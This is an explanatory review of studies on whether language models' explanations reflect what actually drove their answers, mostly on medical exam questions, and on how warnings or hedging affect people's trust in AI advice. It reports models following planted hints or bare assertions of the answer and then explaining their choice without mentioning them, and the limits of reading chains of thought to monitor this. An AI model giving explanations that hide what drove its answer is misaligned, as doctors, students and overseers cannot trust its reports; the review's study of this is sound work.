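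MATCHA, by Jiang and colleagues, measures how easily a model's explanation goes wrong when the model writes it after answering. This is relevant to a doctor who gets a diagnosis from a model and then asks why. Jiang and colleagues present MATCHA as a test of whether right answers hide explanations that have no causal connection to them, but an explanation written after the answer cannot have caused it. MATCHA doesn't test the reasoning that current reasoning models write before answering. The five models tested are also small and old by now. The altered questions had some effect on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are old too.

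The abstract of the first version of the MATCHA paper, *Misaligning Reasoning with Answers*, named education and healthcare as domains where reasoning is key to trust. The experiments used no clinical cases or teaching tasks, and no doctors, patients, teachers or students took part. The results are a reason to check explanations in those settings, but the percentages don't predict how often explanations will be wrong there.

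### Reading finished conversations

Interventions require running the model again, which is no help to a hospital or school that has only saved conversations. Santano (2026), in *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*, proposes a check for this situation. A language model reads the question, reasoning and answer, and decides whether the answer follows from the reasoning. It works through six types of inconsistency in a fixed order and assigns the first that fits. In the triangle problem they might look like this:

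| Type | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Absent reasoning | The text only restates the problem |
| Contradictory reasoning | The text argues that the third side is 13 and also that it is 16 |
| Apparent confusion | The text wanders between formulas and reaches no conclusion |
| Reasoning reversal | The text concludes 30, but the answer is 32 |
| Abandoned reasoning | The text notes that the answer must be in millimetres, but the answer is in centimetres |
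| Perfunctory reasoning | The text is only "This is a right triangle", and the answer is 30 |

To test the scanner, Santano assembled 60 transcripts from an AI safety evaluation and edited some of them to introduce a particular fault. Using Claude Opus 4.6 to read the transcripts, the scanner found 71% of the inconsistent ones, and 96% of the transcripts it flagged as inconsistent were. It correctly identified none of the five with contradictory reasoning. With two cheaper models, it found 63% and 39% of the inconsistent transcripts.

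Santano then ran the scanner on real transcripts from three models. The inconsistency rate ranged from 0% to 26%, depending on the model and the task. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate, on multiple-choice questions about how developers train models. In one transcript, its reasoning ended with the conclusion that a piece of text came from an evaluation, but its answer was the option for early training.

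Most of the cases in Gemini's 26% involved perfunctory reasoning rather than contradiction. Gemini returns only a summary of its reasoning, so the summary may have been thin when the reasoning was not. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most common fault on two of the tasks was absent reasoning, and in one example the reasoning field was empty. An empty field leaves nothing to check, so it is a good reason to distrust the transcript as evidence, but it doesn't suggest that the answer is wrong.

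Comparing several attempts at the same question can reveal problems that a single transcript doesn't. *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Su and colleagues, AAAI 2026) presents a method called RACE that makes this comparison. In one example, a model was asked which city is home to the headquarters of a multinational company founded by Robert Smith. Three of four attempts answered New York, which would seem reassuring if only the answers were checked. But one attempt reasoned about Smith Barney, another about "Smith & Nance" and a third about Ogilvy. The researchers labelled the answer a hallucination, meaning a plausible but false statement.

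RACE first condenses each chain of thought to the steps that lead to the answer. It then adds four scores with equal weight:

Risk = answer disagreement + poor fit between reasoning and answers + reasoning disagreement + discarded material

The first of RACE's four scores rises when the attempts give different answers, the second when the main reasoning does not make the sampled answers predictable, and the third when the other attempts contradict steps in the main reasoning. The fourth score is the share of names and other entities in the full reasoning that disappear when RACE condenses it, which the researchers treat as a sign of speculation. Overall, RACE detected false answers better than the methods they compared it with on four sets of general knowledge and reading questions.

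A high RACE score is a useful warning, but a low one is only limited evidence that an answer is correct. If a model has learned a false rule and applies it every time, its attempts will agree with each other, so RACE would tend to miss a repeated error like the one about the number of children in the Munich feedback. RACE also isn't designed to find correct answers with unfaithful reasoning, because it looks for false answers.

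### What the text alone can reveal

Unsound or inconsistent reasoning matters whatever its cause, and a clinic or school could routinely check transcripts for it before and after adopting a model. But as Santano acknowledges, a transcript can pass a consistency check even if the model wrote all its reasoning to fit an answer it had already reached.

Even better readers may be unable to tell from a model's reasoning what drove its behaviour. *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* introduces nine tasks in which the reasoning omits or misrepresents what drove the behaviour. Both leading language models and human reviewers often did no better than chance on them. The researchers chose tasks on which reading fails, so the results don't show how common such cases are.

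Gema and colleagues tested how much a model's reasoning helps to detect that the model adapted its answer to a user's preference, beyond what the answer already shows. Given the context, the answer and the reasoning, GPT-5.6-Luna scored between 0.71 and 0.73 at this task, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Without the reasoning, it scored at most 0.02 lower, with no detectable difference when the preference came from a lookup.

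## Do medical models' explanations name what drove the diagnosis?

Researchers have run such tests on medical exam questions, mostly from MedQA, a collection in the style of the US medical licensing exam. An explanation of a diagnosis can cite a finding that made no difference to the answer, or leave out something that did. The evidence for omissions is fairly strong, at least when researchers plant a suggestion in the question. The evidence that cited findings made no difference is weaker, because when researchers remove a finding, the answer can stay the same for several reasons.

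### Removing the findings that a model cites

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, gave 150 MedQA questions to six models. Each model answered and named the key clinical concepts behind its answer, typically five. The researchers then deleted one concept at a time from the question and asked again. Their causal faithfulness score is the share of cited concepts whose removal changed the answer:

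CFS = |{c ∈ C : A(q \ c) ≠ A(q)}| / |C|

C is the set of cited concepts, A(q) is the answer to the full question, and A(q \ c) is the answer after concept c is removed from the question.

In their worked case, a newborn girl has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. Her mother was exposed to lithium early in the pregnancy and had an alcohol use disorder. GPT-4o-mini had to choose what an evaluation would most likely find. It chose low parathyroid hormone, which fits DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder that can affect the face, the heart and the parathyroid glands.

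| Concept that GPT-4o-mini cited | Answer after removal |
|---|---|
| Abnormal features (jaw and palate) | Unchanged |
| Heart defect | Changed |
| Mother's substance use | Unchanged |
| DiGeorge syndrome | Changed |
| Hypoparathyroidism (low parathyroid hormone) | Changed |

The score is 3/5, or 0.60, and Bolla and colleagues call the other two concepts post-hoc rationalisations.

Across all six models, only 23.3% of the cited concepts, or fewer than 1.2 out of five, changed the answer when removed. The proportion was lower for correct answers (0.212) than for incorrect ones (0.398). Bolla and colleagues suggest that models often reach right answers by shortcuts and then write plausible clinical reasons for them.

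### When several findings point to the same diagnosis

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024), a paper on interpreting neural networks, describes a problem with this kind of inference. Two rocks hit a bottle at once, each hard enough to shatter it. The bottle would still break if only one rock hit it, so someone who tested the rocks by removing them one at a time would conclude that neither mattered.

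The same thing happens with clinical findings. Suppose a patient has crushing chest pain, an ECG typical of a heart attack and high troponin, a blood marker of heart damage. If any one of the three were missing, a competent doctor would probably still diagnose a heart attack. An explanation that cites all three could therefore be accurate and still score 0/3.

The newborn's heart defect alone is strongly associated with DiGeorge syndrome, so GPT-4o-mini may not have needed the jaw and palate. The lithium points towards another option, an abnormal tricuspid valve, and a good explanation might mention it to reject that option. Deleting it would only strengthen the case for the chosen answer, so the score would count the lithium as unused even if the model had used it. Bolla and colleagues acknowledge that a deletion can also leave redundant clues in place, so their score may understate what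 the model used.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, deleted sentences from the model's reasoning instead of findings from the question. This changed Claude Opus 4.6's answers to 486 medical questions less than 2% of the time. In one case, a man has a mottled rash on his feet and a failing kidney two weeks after a heart catheterisation. The model diagnoses cholesterol embolisation, in which fragments from an artery wall block smaller vessels. One sentence of its reasoning notes a raised count of eosinophils, a type of white blood cell. Deleting that sentence would hardly matter, since the catheterisation, rash and kidney failure already suggest the diagnosis, and the model can still read the eosinophil count in the question.

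Basu and Chakraborty answer the redundancy objection mathematically. If a model has k independent routes to an answer, they argue, removing one step can change the answer at most 1/k of the time. When GPT-5.4 judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, removing a step changed its answer 0.1% of the time. They infer that redundancy could explain this result only if the model had at least 1,000 routes, which is absurd.

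But their inequality gives the opposite result:

rate ≤ 1/k, so k ≤ 1/rate = 1/0.001 = 1,000

It sets a maximum of 1,000 routes, but two are enough to explain a rate of zero. If either route can produce the answer alone, breaking only one never changes the answer.

In another, more informative experiment, they wrote artificial film reviews, some with a single clue and some with conflicting clues, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story. For Claude Opus, deleting a sentence of reasoning changed the answer 3% of the time with a single clue and 35% of the time with conflicting ones. The rate also rose for DeepSeek-V3.2 (from 8% to 28%) and GPT-OSS-120B (from 18% to 30%). A low rate therefore reflects both how clear-cut the question is and how the model works.

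A fairer test would remove findings in groups, which Bolla and colleagues list as future work. If an explanation is accurate, removing everything it cites should usually change the answer, while removing the same amount of uncited material should not. In the heart attack example, removing the ECG and the troponin together would leave only chest pain, which has many causes.

### When an answer changes by chance

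The score can also be too high. Two of the three concepts that changed GPT-4o-mini's answer, DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism, are the model's inferences and don't appear in the newborn's case as printed. The closest text is the answer option about parathyroid hormone, so it is unclear what the researchers removed. If they removed nothing, the answer changed by chance. Counting only the concepts that appear in the case lowers the score from 0.60 to 1/3, or 0.33.

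GPT-4o-mini's answer to this question was in fact unstable. The researchers also had the question paraphrased three times, with instructions to keep every clinical detail, and one paraphrase led the model to choose a different option. (The excerpt they print from that paraphrase has "distinct facial features" where the original has the jaw and palate, so it may have lost some detail.)

Models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Bolla and colleagues measured this by asking each unaltered question ten times. The table's third column gives the share of those repeats that differed from the model's usual answer.

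| Model | Accuracy | Repeats with a different answer | Causal faithfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 8% | 0.25 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 72% | 17% | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 82% | 8% | 0.33 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 83% | 9% | 0.13 |
| MedGemma-27B | 87% | 4% | 0.23 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 55% | 27% | 0.28 |

On average, the models gave a different answer in about 12% of repeats with nothing removed, and the score does not correct for this randomness. If the removal test involved as much of it, chance could account for about half of the 23.3%. It could account for nearly all of OpenBioLLM's score but little of MedGemma's.

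Chance may also explain why wrong answers scored higher than right ones. Models tend to get a question wrong when they are unsure, and then deleting almost any part of the question can easily change the answer. Consistent with this, the more often a model repeated its answer, the lower its score (a correlation of −0.47). Clear-cut questions probably also contain more findings that point to the same answer. Bolla and colleagues interpret the correlation as a sign of stable shortcuts. They may be right in some cases, but a model that used several good clues on easy questions would produce the same pattern.

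Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, dealt with chance better, though on fewer questions and older models. They took 30 MedQA cases and collected 50 responses to each version, with and without each finding. That let them measure how far a finding shifted the whole distribution of answers. They then compared this effect with how often the model's explanations mentioned the finding:

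Faithfulness = correlation between a finding's effect and how often explanations cite it

A model would score 1 if it cited findings in proportion to their influence and 0 if its citations were unrelated to their influence. GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. The uncertainty is large (for Claude, the 90% interval runs from 0.01 to 0.59), but the explanations seem to have been loosely related to the findings that influenced the diagnoses. Matton and colleagues also removed findings one at a time, and they acknowledge that this method sometimes fails when findings are correlated.

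### The same test on commercial models

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) ran three tests on ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 100 MedQA questions. In the removal test, each model gave at most five steps of reasoning and had to quote the words in the case that each step relied on. The researchers then blanked out one quotation at a time from the case and asked the question again. The answer changed after 10% of removals for ChatGPT, 12% for Claude and 11% for Gemini.

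Their own example shows that deleting a phrase can remove very little information. A baby boy has recurrent bacterial infections, light skin, silver hair and unusual white blood cells, which together suggest Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare immune disorder. The researchers blanked out "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still mentioned that he had been in hospital several times with bacterial infections. The text also still described his hair and white blood cells.

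Afolabi and colleagues also report that removals improved the models' answers more often than they harmed them, and they take this as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. The figures don't support that. For ChatGPT, removals corrected a wrong answer 31% of the time and spoiled a right one 5% of the time, but it had answered only 8 questions wrongly and 92 rightly. For one removal per question, that works out as:

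Corrected: 8 × 0.31 ≈ 2.5

Spoiled: 92 × 0.05 ≈ 4.6

So the removals spoiled more right answers than they corrected wrong ones. The same calculation gives about 2 corrected and 9 spoiled for Claude, and 2 and 8 for Gemini. Average accuracy fell from 92% to 90% for ChatGPT, from 86% to 78% for Claude and from 89% to 84% for Gemini. Still, wrong answers changed more easily than right ones, as in Bolla's study, which again fits the idea that the wrong answers were the uncertain ones.

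The removal tests all found that most single deletions leave the answer alone, but their rates differ widely.

| Study | What the researchers removed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Bolla and colleagues | A concept the model cited, from the question | 13% to 33%, depending on the model |
| Afolabi and colleagues | Words the model quoted, from the question | 10% to 12% |
| Basu and Chakraborty | A sentence of the model's reasoning | Under 2% (Claude Opus 4.6), 24% (o4-mini), 48% (Grok-4 with reasoning) |

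The rates in this table depend on what the researchers deleted, how much of the same information was left and how sure the model was to begin with, so no single figure is a good estimate of how much of a medical explanation is true. Basu and Chakraborty's test also can't be run when a model gives no reasons, and GPT-OSS-120B answered 62% of the medical questions with a single letter.

### Changing a finding instead of removing it

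If a doctor changes "acute" to "chronic" in a question, a model's reasoning should reflect the change even when the answer stays the same. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* with edits that reversed the severity of a condition, negated a finding, or changed the patient's age or sex. Their full audit covered 14 models, four sets of medical questions, 30 types of edit and about 364,000 responses.

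In one example, Llama-3.1-8B was asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness and correctly answered acetazolamide. When the researchers changed "acute" to "chronic", the model's reasoning was still about acute mountain sickness, and its answer was the same.

The main measure is the share of edits that the reasoning doesn't mention and that don't change the answer. It was 72.9% across the 11 models whose reasoning the researchers could examine. The other figures in this table follow from those the researchers report.

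| | Answer unchanged | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the edit | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning doesn't mention the edit | 72.9% | 16.6% |

Keeping the original answer was usually reasonable. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions, and in 98.5% of them neither clearly thought that the edit had made that answer wrong. The 72.9% is therefore evidence about what the reasoning mentions, not about wrong answers. A model could also take into account that a patient is 70 instead of 40 and leave it out of the explanation because it makes no difference, as a doctor might. But an explanation that discusses acute mountain sickness when the question is about the chronic form addresses a different question from the one asked.

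The 16.6% is more worrying, because in those cases the edit seems to have changed the answer but the reasoning didn't mention it. The clinicians also reviewed 75 cases where an edit had changed the answer, and both judged 10 of the new answers harmful. In one, the model reclassified a patient with signs of sepsis as non-urgent after an edit to the patient's age or sex.

In another test, the researchers cut the reasoning short, deleted or reordered steps, and swapped key words, then let the model continue from there. Accuracy hardly changed, with 11 of the 14 models staying within 1.6 percentage points of their original score. Asking for reasoning didn't improve accuracy. Among nine open-weight models, the median accuracy was 0.4 points lower with reasoning than without.

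These two results are consistent with Lanham and colleagues' finding that a model's answer depends least on its reasoning where the model does well without any. On these questions, the reasoning didn't improve accuracy. The model could also still see the question, so it could solve it again when its reasoning was damaged. Xu, Gao and colleagues call such reasoning "decorative" because it doesn't drive the answer, and they point out that this is a weaker criticism than calling it unfaithful. Decorative reasoning can still help a doctor check the answer if the reasoning is sound.

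### What the explanations leave out

A removal test like Bolla's examines only the concepts that a model cites, so it can't find an influence that the explanation omits. Matton's method can, because it measures the effect of every finding in the case. One of the 30 cases describes a 19-year-old with signs of an eating disorder who collapses at cheerleading practice and refuses treatment, and the question is which long-term management would be best. The finding with the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers was her mental state on arrival, but none of its explanations mentioned it. Nearly all of them mentioned her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had much smaller effects.

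Most of the evidence on what explanations leave out comes from tests that plant a hint in the question. In another test, Afolabi and colleagues added a line to each question stating that a particular option was correct. When the hint was wrong, ChatGPT followed it 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT and Gemini never mentioned the wrong hint in their explanations. Claude mentioned it in 51% of cases, but followed it just as often in those cases as in the others. When the hint was right, none of the three mentioned it.

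The researchers presented the hint as a fact about the right answer, so it isn't surprising that the models followed it. The explanations are the bigger problem, because a doctor reading one would see two to four sentences of medical reasoning for a wrong diagnosis and nothing to show that the diagnosis came from a line in the prompt.

In the third test, the researchers checked whether the position of the options influenced the models. They showed each model three example questions whose right answer was always B, then a new question whose right answer was in another position. The models wrongly picked B only 1% or 2% of the time. Their explanations never mentioned position, but there was almost no influence to disclose. Option order may still affect other models. When Xu, Gao and colleagues shuffled the options, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell by 38.8 points.

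Ji, Guo and colleagues tried more kinds of hint in *MedOmni-45°*. They tested seven models on 1,804 medical questions, each with seven types of hint in two versions. The hints included a user's suggestion, an appeal to clinical guidelines, a highlighted option and a reminder of the model's own earlier answer. Their faithfulness score is the share of switches to the hinted answer in which the model's reasoning credited the hint.

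Scores varied widely by model and by type of hint. QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, reached 84%, while GPT-4o stayed between 20% and 30%. On average, models acknowledged fewer than 10% of the hints based on their own earlier answers, though these hints rarely changed an answer. Appeals to guidelines affected the models least.

The 45° in the name refers to a plot of safety against accuracy, where a model with equal scores lies on the diagonal. QwQ-32B came closest, at 43.81°. The angle measures only how balanced the two scores are, so a model that scored 50 on both would lie exactly on the diagonal. Ji and colleagues also report a trade-off between safety and accuracy (a correlation of −0.53), but with only seven models, a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance.

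### The full reasoning mentions more than the reply

The gap between QwQ-32B and GPT-4o may arise partly because the researchers could read QwQ-32B's whole chain of thought, whereas GPT-4o writes only a reply. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) compared chains of thought with replies for the same answers. It used 8,627 medical questions and three models: GPT-5.4, which does not show its reasoning, and gpt-oss-120b and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which do.

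The researchers added one misleading sentence to each question, either a made-up clinical claim that supported a wrong option or a bare assertion that the wrong option was correct. All three models chose the wrong option more often after the assertion than after the made-up claim. GPT-5.4 chose it 49% of the time after the assertion and 21% after the made-up claim. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 73% and 63%.

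The apparent source of the sentence also mattered. GPT-5.4 was 71 points more likely to choose the wrong option when an assertion was attributed to an authority, but only 4 points more likely when it was attributed to the patient. This is somewhat reassuring when patients describe their own theories to a chatbot, but less so when a colleague's notes already contain a mistaken diagnosis.

The researchers then checked 1,153 of the questions to see whether the models mentioned the misleading sentence. The two open models mentioned it in their full reasoning in 81% to 98% of cases. Replies mentioned it much less often, especially for assertions. But some of these omissions may be harmless, because a model may leave out a misleading sentence that it ignored. The last column of this table therefore gives the share of replies that both chose the wrong option and left the sentence out, calculated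 from the reported figures.

| Model and type of sentence | Reply doesn't mention it | Of those, chose the wrong option | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, false evidence | 10% | 9% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, assertion | 73% | 88% | 64% |
| gpt-oss-120b, false evidence | 54% | 15% | 8% |
| gpt-oss-120b, assertion | 93% | 72% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4, false evidence | 52% | 2% | 1% |
| GPT-5.4, assertion | 87% | 61% | 53% |

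Replies nearly always mentioned the false evidence that had misled a model, so a doctor would at least have a claim to check. But when a model had been misled by an assertion, it usually gave other reasons for its answer. GPT-5.4 was both misled and gave other reasons in about half of all its replies to questions with an assertion.

Even a model's full reasoning sometimes omits what influenced its answer. Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 chains of thought in which DeepSeek-R1 reached the wrong option without mentioning a misleading sentence in the question. They cut each chain off at various points, removed the misleading sentence from the question, and had the model finish the reasoning 30 times from each point. If the model still tended to choose the wrong option, the sentence must have already influenced the reasoning before the cut. The wrong option typically became as likely as not about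 a third of the way through when the sentence gave false evidence, and nearly three-quarters of the way through when it made an assertion. The researchers had no comparison with ordinary reasoning, so the later shift may only mean that models often settle on an answer late.

They also tested whether another model, GPT-4.1-mini, could pick out the misled answers without being told what the researchers had added. They set the threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of normal answers. When the researchers gave it advice on what to look for, which they had worked out from the same data, it caught 78% of misled answers from gpt-oss-120b's full reasoning but at most 32% from replies alone. Without the advice, it caught 46% from the full reasoning and at most 18% from replies. A hospital whose supplier hides the full reasoning could check only the replies.

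### Do models that agree share their reasons?

A doctor who distrusts one model's explanation might ask a second model. In Bolla's study, pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared 8.8% of the concepts they cited. This overlap is the number of shared concepts divided by the number of distinct concepts across both lists, so two lists of five with one concept in common overlap by 1/9, or 11%. Bolla and colleagues conclude that agreement between models can hide different reasoning.

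However, when the researchers asked the same model the same question repeatedly, its lists of concepts overlapped by only 3% to 13%, depending on the model, averaging about 7%. Lists from two different models therefore overlapped about as much as lists from two runs of one model. Yet the full text of a model's reasoning was similar in meaning from run to run, with similarity scores between 0.66 and 0.89 out of 1. The models probably often used different names for the same finding, such as "cardiac anomalies" in one list and "overriding great vessel" in another.

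The 8.8% is thus poor evidence that the models reasoned differently. There is still good reason not to rely too much on agreement, because models trained on similar text can make the same mistake. Proposals to have a system withhold an answer when models disagree would not catch these shared mistakes.

### How far the results carry over to clinical tools

The clearest recurring finding is that models follow a plain assertion of the answer, then often explain their answer without mentioning the assertion. Three teams found this with different questions, hints and models. How often it happens varies a great deal and depends on whether the researchers read the full reasoning or only the reply. Studies also repeatedly found that most single deletions leave the answer unchanged, but this is harder to interpret. Only one study found low overlap between models' reasons, and that may largely result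 from how the researchers compared the lists.

All of these tests used multiple-choice questions. According to the review *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (October 2026), faithfulness is the clearest gap in how researchers evaluate clinical reasoning. The review lists only one direct clinical test of faithfulness, Afolabi's, and describes it as small and limited to multiple choice. It recommends extending such tests to cases where the model writes its own list of possible diagnoses.

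The exam format affects the results. With five options, a model's answer can stay the same even though its confidence has dropped or its second choice has changed, and a doctor would want to know about both. The options also give the model hints, as "low parathyroid hormone" did in the newborn's case. Exam writers choose details that lead to one best answer, while a real record is long, repetitive and sometimes contradictory. If a finding appears in six notes, deleting it from one won't change the answer. If findings conflict, each may matter more, as the clues did in the mixed film reviews.

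None of the studies tested a complete clinical product either. A tool like OpenEvidence looks up medical sources and gives them to the model along with the doctor's question. Those sources might base the explanation on something the doctor can check, or they might contain the kind of misleading sentence that Linzmayer and Elhadad planted. Linzmayer and Elhadad say such a sentence could realistically arise when a wrong diagnosis is copied from note to note until it looks like established history.

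Many of the models are also old or small. The three that Matton tested date from 2024 or earlier, and most of those Xu and Gao tested have 7 to 14 billion parameters. The newest in any of these studies are GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both released newer models since. In Linzmayer and Elhadad's study, GPT-5.4 followed misleading sentences less often than the two open-weight models did, so stronger models may well be harder to mislead. But its replies were no more open about assertions than those of the much smaller DeepSeek-R1.

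## Can warnings, training or design correct misplaced trust?

Models often leave out what drove their answers, and readers often miss errors in what the models do write. Researchers have therefore tried training people, warning them, making chatbots sound less sure, and changing when and how people see a model's advice. Most of these measures make people more sceptical, which can lead them to reject more correct advice as well as more wrong advice.

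If p is the share of the advice that is right, the effect on the user's accuracy is roughly:

Change in accuracy = (1 − p) × fall in wrong acceptances − p × rise in wrong rejections

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and a warning cuts the share of wrong advice that people accept from 50% to 30% but raises the share of right advice that they reject from 5% to 8%. The share of advice that people judge correctly changes by 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 3 = −0.7 percentage points, so the warning leaves them slightly worse off. When a model is mostly accurate, people need some clue about which answers are wrong.

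Training doesn't reliably give them one, since even the trained physicians in Qazi's trial scored lower when the advice was flawed.

### A traffic light for trained physicians

The same research team then tried to supply such a clue. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial posted in June 2026, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

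The control group saw the recommendations alone. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, along with a confidence rating and a coloured light for each recommendation. According to the trial's registration, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average set the colour:

- red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy
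- orange if it was above that but below 100%
- green if it was 100%

The group with the light scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Everyone in the trial had AI training, so this gain was in addition to any effect of the training. No group saw only the accuracy figure or only the light, so the trial doesn't show which helped.

The abstract gives only the average over all six cases, not separate results for right and wrong advice, and quite different effects could produce the same average. If the light made no difference when the advice was right, it must have raised scores on the three flawed cases by about 15 points. If it lowered scores by 5 points when the advice was right, it must have raised them by about 20 when the advice was wrong.

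This matters because half of the advice in the trial was wrong. If only one recommendation in ten were wrong, a light with no loss would raise scores by about 1.5 points, while the light with the 5-point loss would lower them by about 2.5.

### Warning people that the AI makes mistakes

A general warning is much easier to provide than a light for every case. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, tested warnings in three experiments on a simulated diagnosis task. Participants looked at images of invented tissue samples and decided whether each patient had a fictitious disease, based on whether most of the cells were dark or light. A simulated AI labelled each sample positive or negative, without giving reasons. It was right on 50 of the 60 samples and wrong on the other ten, which all had the same 60:40 split of colours. Participants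 then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

In the first experiment, 175 students were told that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. The other two experiments used a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. This table gives participants' error rates on the kind of sample that the AI always got wrong. (For the second experiment, the figures average two versions of the task.)

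| Experiment | What participants were told | Errors with the AI on | Errors afterwards, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, but no AI help | 4% | 6% |

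Warnings reduced wrong acceptances in the first two experiments. In the third, the warning made no significant difference while the AI was on. Vicente and Matute recommend stating the error rate instead of the accuracy rate, but the difference between "20% wrong" and "80% correct" was not statistically significant.

The AI's bias persisted in participants' judgments after the researchers switched the AI off. In the third experiment, unwarned participants who had used the AI kept making significantly more errors than those who had never used it. Those who had used it were also more inclined to follow its bias on new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which have no right answer.

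It is less clear that the warning prevented this, because warned participants did not differ significantly from either the unwarned participants or those who had never used the AI. In the first two experiments, warnings had no significant effect on how people classified the evenly split samples.

The warnings didn't noticeably increase errors where the AI was right, so there was no sign that they made participants reject more correct answers. But participants could see the right answer for themselves on most samples, and patients and students often can't.

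Many participants followed the AI even though they knew it made mistakes. In the third experiment, 81% of the unwarned group said they had noticed errors, and these participants estimated the AI's error rate at 19% on average, close to the true 17%. People evidently can't tell when to overrule an AI just from knowing how often it is wrong.

In *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, Nagashima, Hladký and Rief tested a warning at a school in Tokyo. They recruited 270 pupils aged 12 and 13, of whom 252 were present for the study. The pupils practised simultaneous equations with a tutoring program in which a cartoon fox named Maddox gave hints. One group read that Maddox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about his guidance. The other group was told only to read his messages carefully.

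Pupils who had read the warning about Maddox asked Maddox for more hints than the other group did, 1.09 per step compared with 0.75. The groups' error rates and time per step did not differ significantly. The warned pupils may have wanted to check what Maddox had told them, or felt less sure of themselves.

The researchers wrote all of Maddox's hints in advance and none contained a mistake, so the experiment couldn't measure how often pupils accepted wrong hints. The similar error rates are some evidence that pupils did not start rejecting good hints, but the researchers did not measure this directly. Many pupils missed the final test because classes were cancelled, so the effect on learning is unknown.

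### Chatbots that sound less sure

A chatbot can also put the warning in its answer. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but…", participants agreed with it less and answered more accurately. An exploratory analysis suggested that they accepted fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some. If they also rejected more correct answers, those added errors must have been fewer than the errors they avoided, because accuracy rose overall. The impersonal "It's not clear, but…" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

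Misplaced trust is harder to correct in students. Li and colleagues found that learners seldom reported a chatbot's errors, then tried one chatbot that always expressed uncertainty and another that gave shorter answers.

When the chatbot constantly expressed uncertainty, learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. The researchers concluded that the uncertainty signal needed to be more credible and that learners needed to stay engaged when they stopped using the chatbot. A learner who gives up on a chatbot avoids its errors but also loses its right answers. And if a chatbot hedges every reply, learners can't use the hedging to tell which replies need checking.

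Shorter answers helped learners detect logical errors, perhaps because a gap between two steps is easier to see when there is less text. Shorter answers did not lead learners to consult other resources more, which would limit the benefit for factual errors, since a false formula can look just as convincing in a short answer. The published abstract doesn't report whether shorter answers also led learners to reject more correct answers.

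Hedging would be more useful if the chatbot did it only when it was likely to be wrong. Research led by Mark Steyvers found that people generally overestimate language models' accuracy (UC Irvine, 2025). Steyvers uses the term "calibration gap" for the difference between what models know and what people think they know, and says that explanations can be adjusted to help users gauge uncertainty. This requires the model to have a usable estimate of its own uncertainty.

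### Reasons or highlights for tutors

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) varied the explanation that came with an AI's verdict. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 non-tutors to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective, meaning that it was sincere and specific and credited the student's effort. GPT-4 supplied the verdicts, and the researchers chose the examples so that it was right 80% of the time.

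Every participant judged 20 examples in each of five formats. This table combines the results for tutors and non-tutors. In the first row, where participants saw no verdict, the two middle columns show how often they were wrong on examples the AI had got wrong and on examples it had got right.

| Format | Wrong acceptances | Wrong rejections | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 53% | 24% | 71% |
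| Verdict only | 71% | 17% | 72% |
| Verdict and written reasoning | 77% | 14% | 74% |
| Verdict and highlighted text | 72% | 15% | 73% |
| Verdict with both | 78% | 12% | 75% |

Written reasoning significantly increased wrong acceptances and significantly reduced wrong rejections, so it drew people towards the AI's verdict whether or not the verdict was right. Highlighting had no significant effect on either kind of error. Neither kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy. Participants spent about 6 or 7 seconds on an example with only a verdict and 10 to 13 seconds on one with an explanation.

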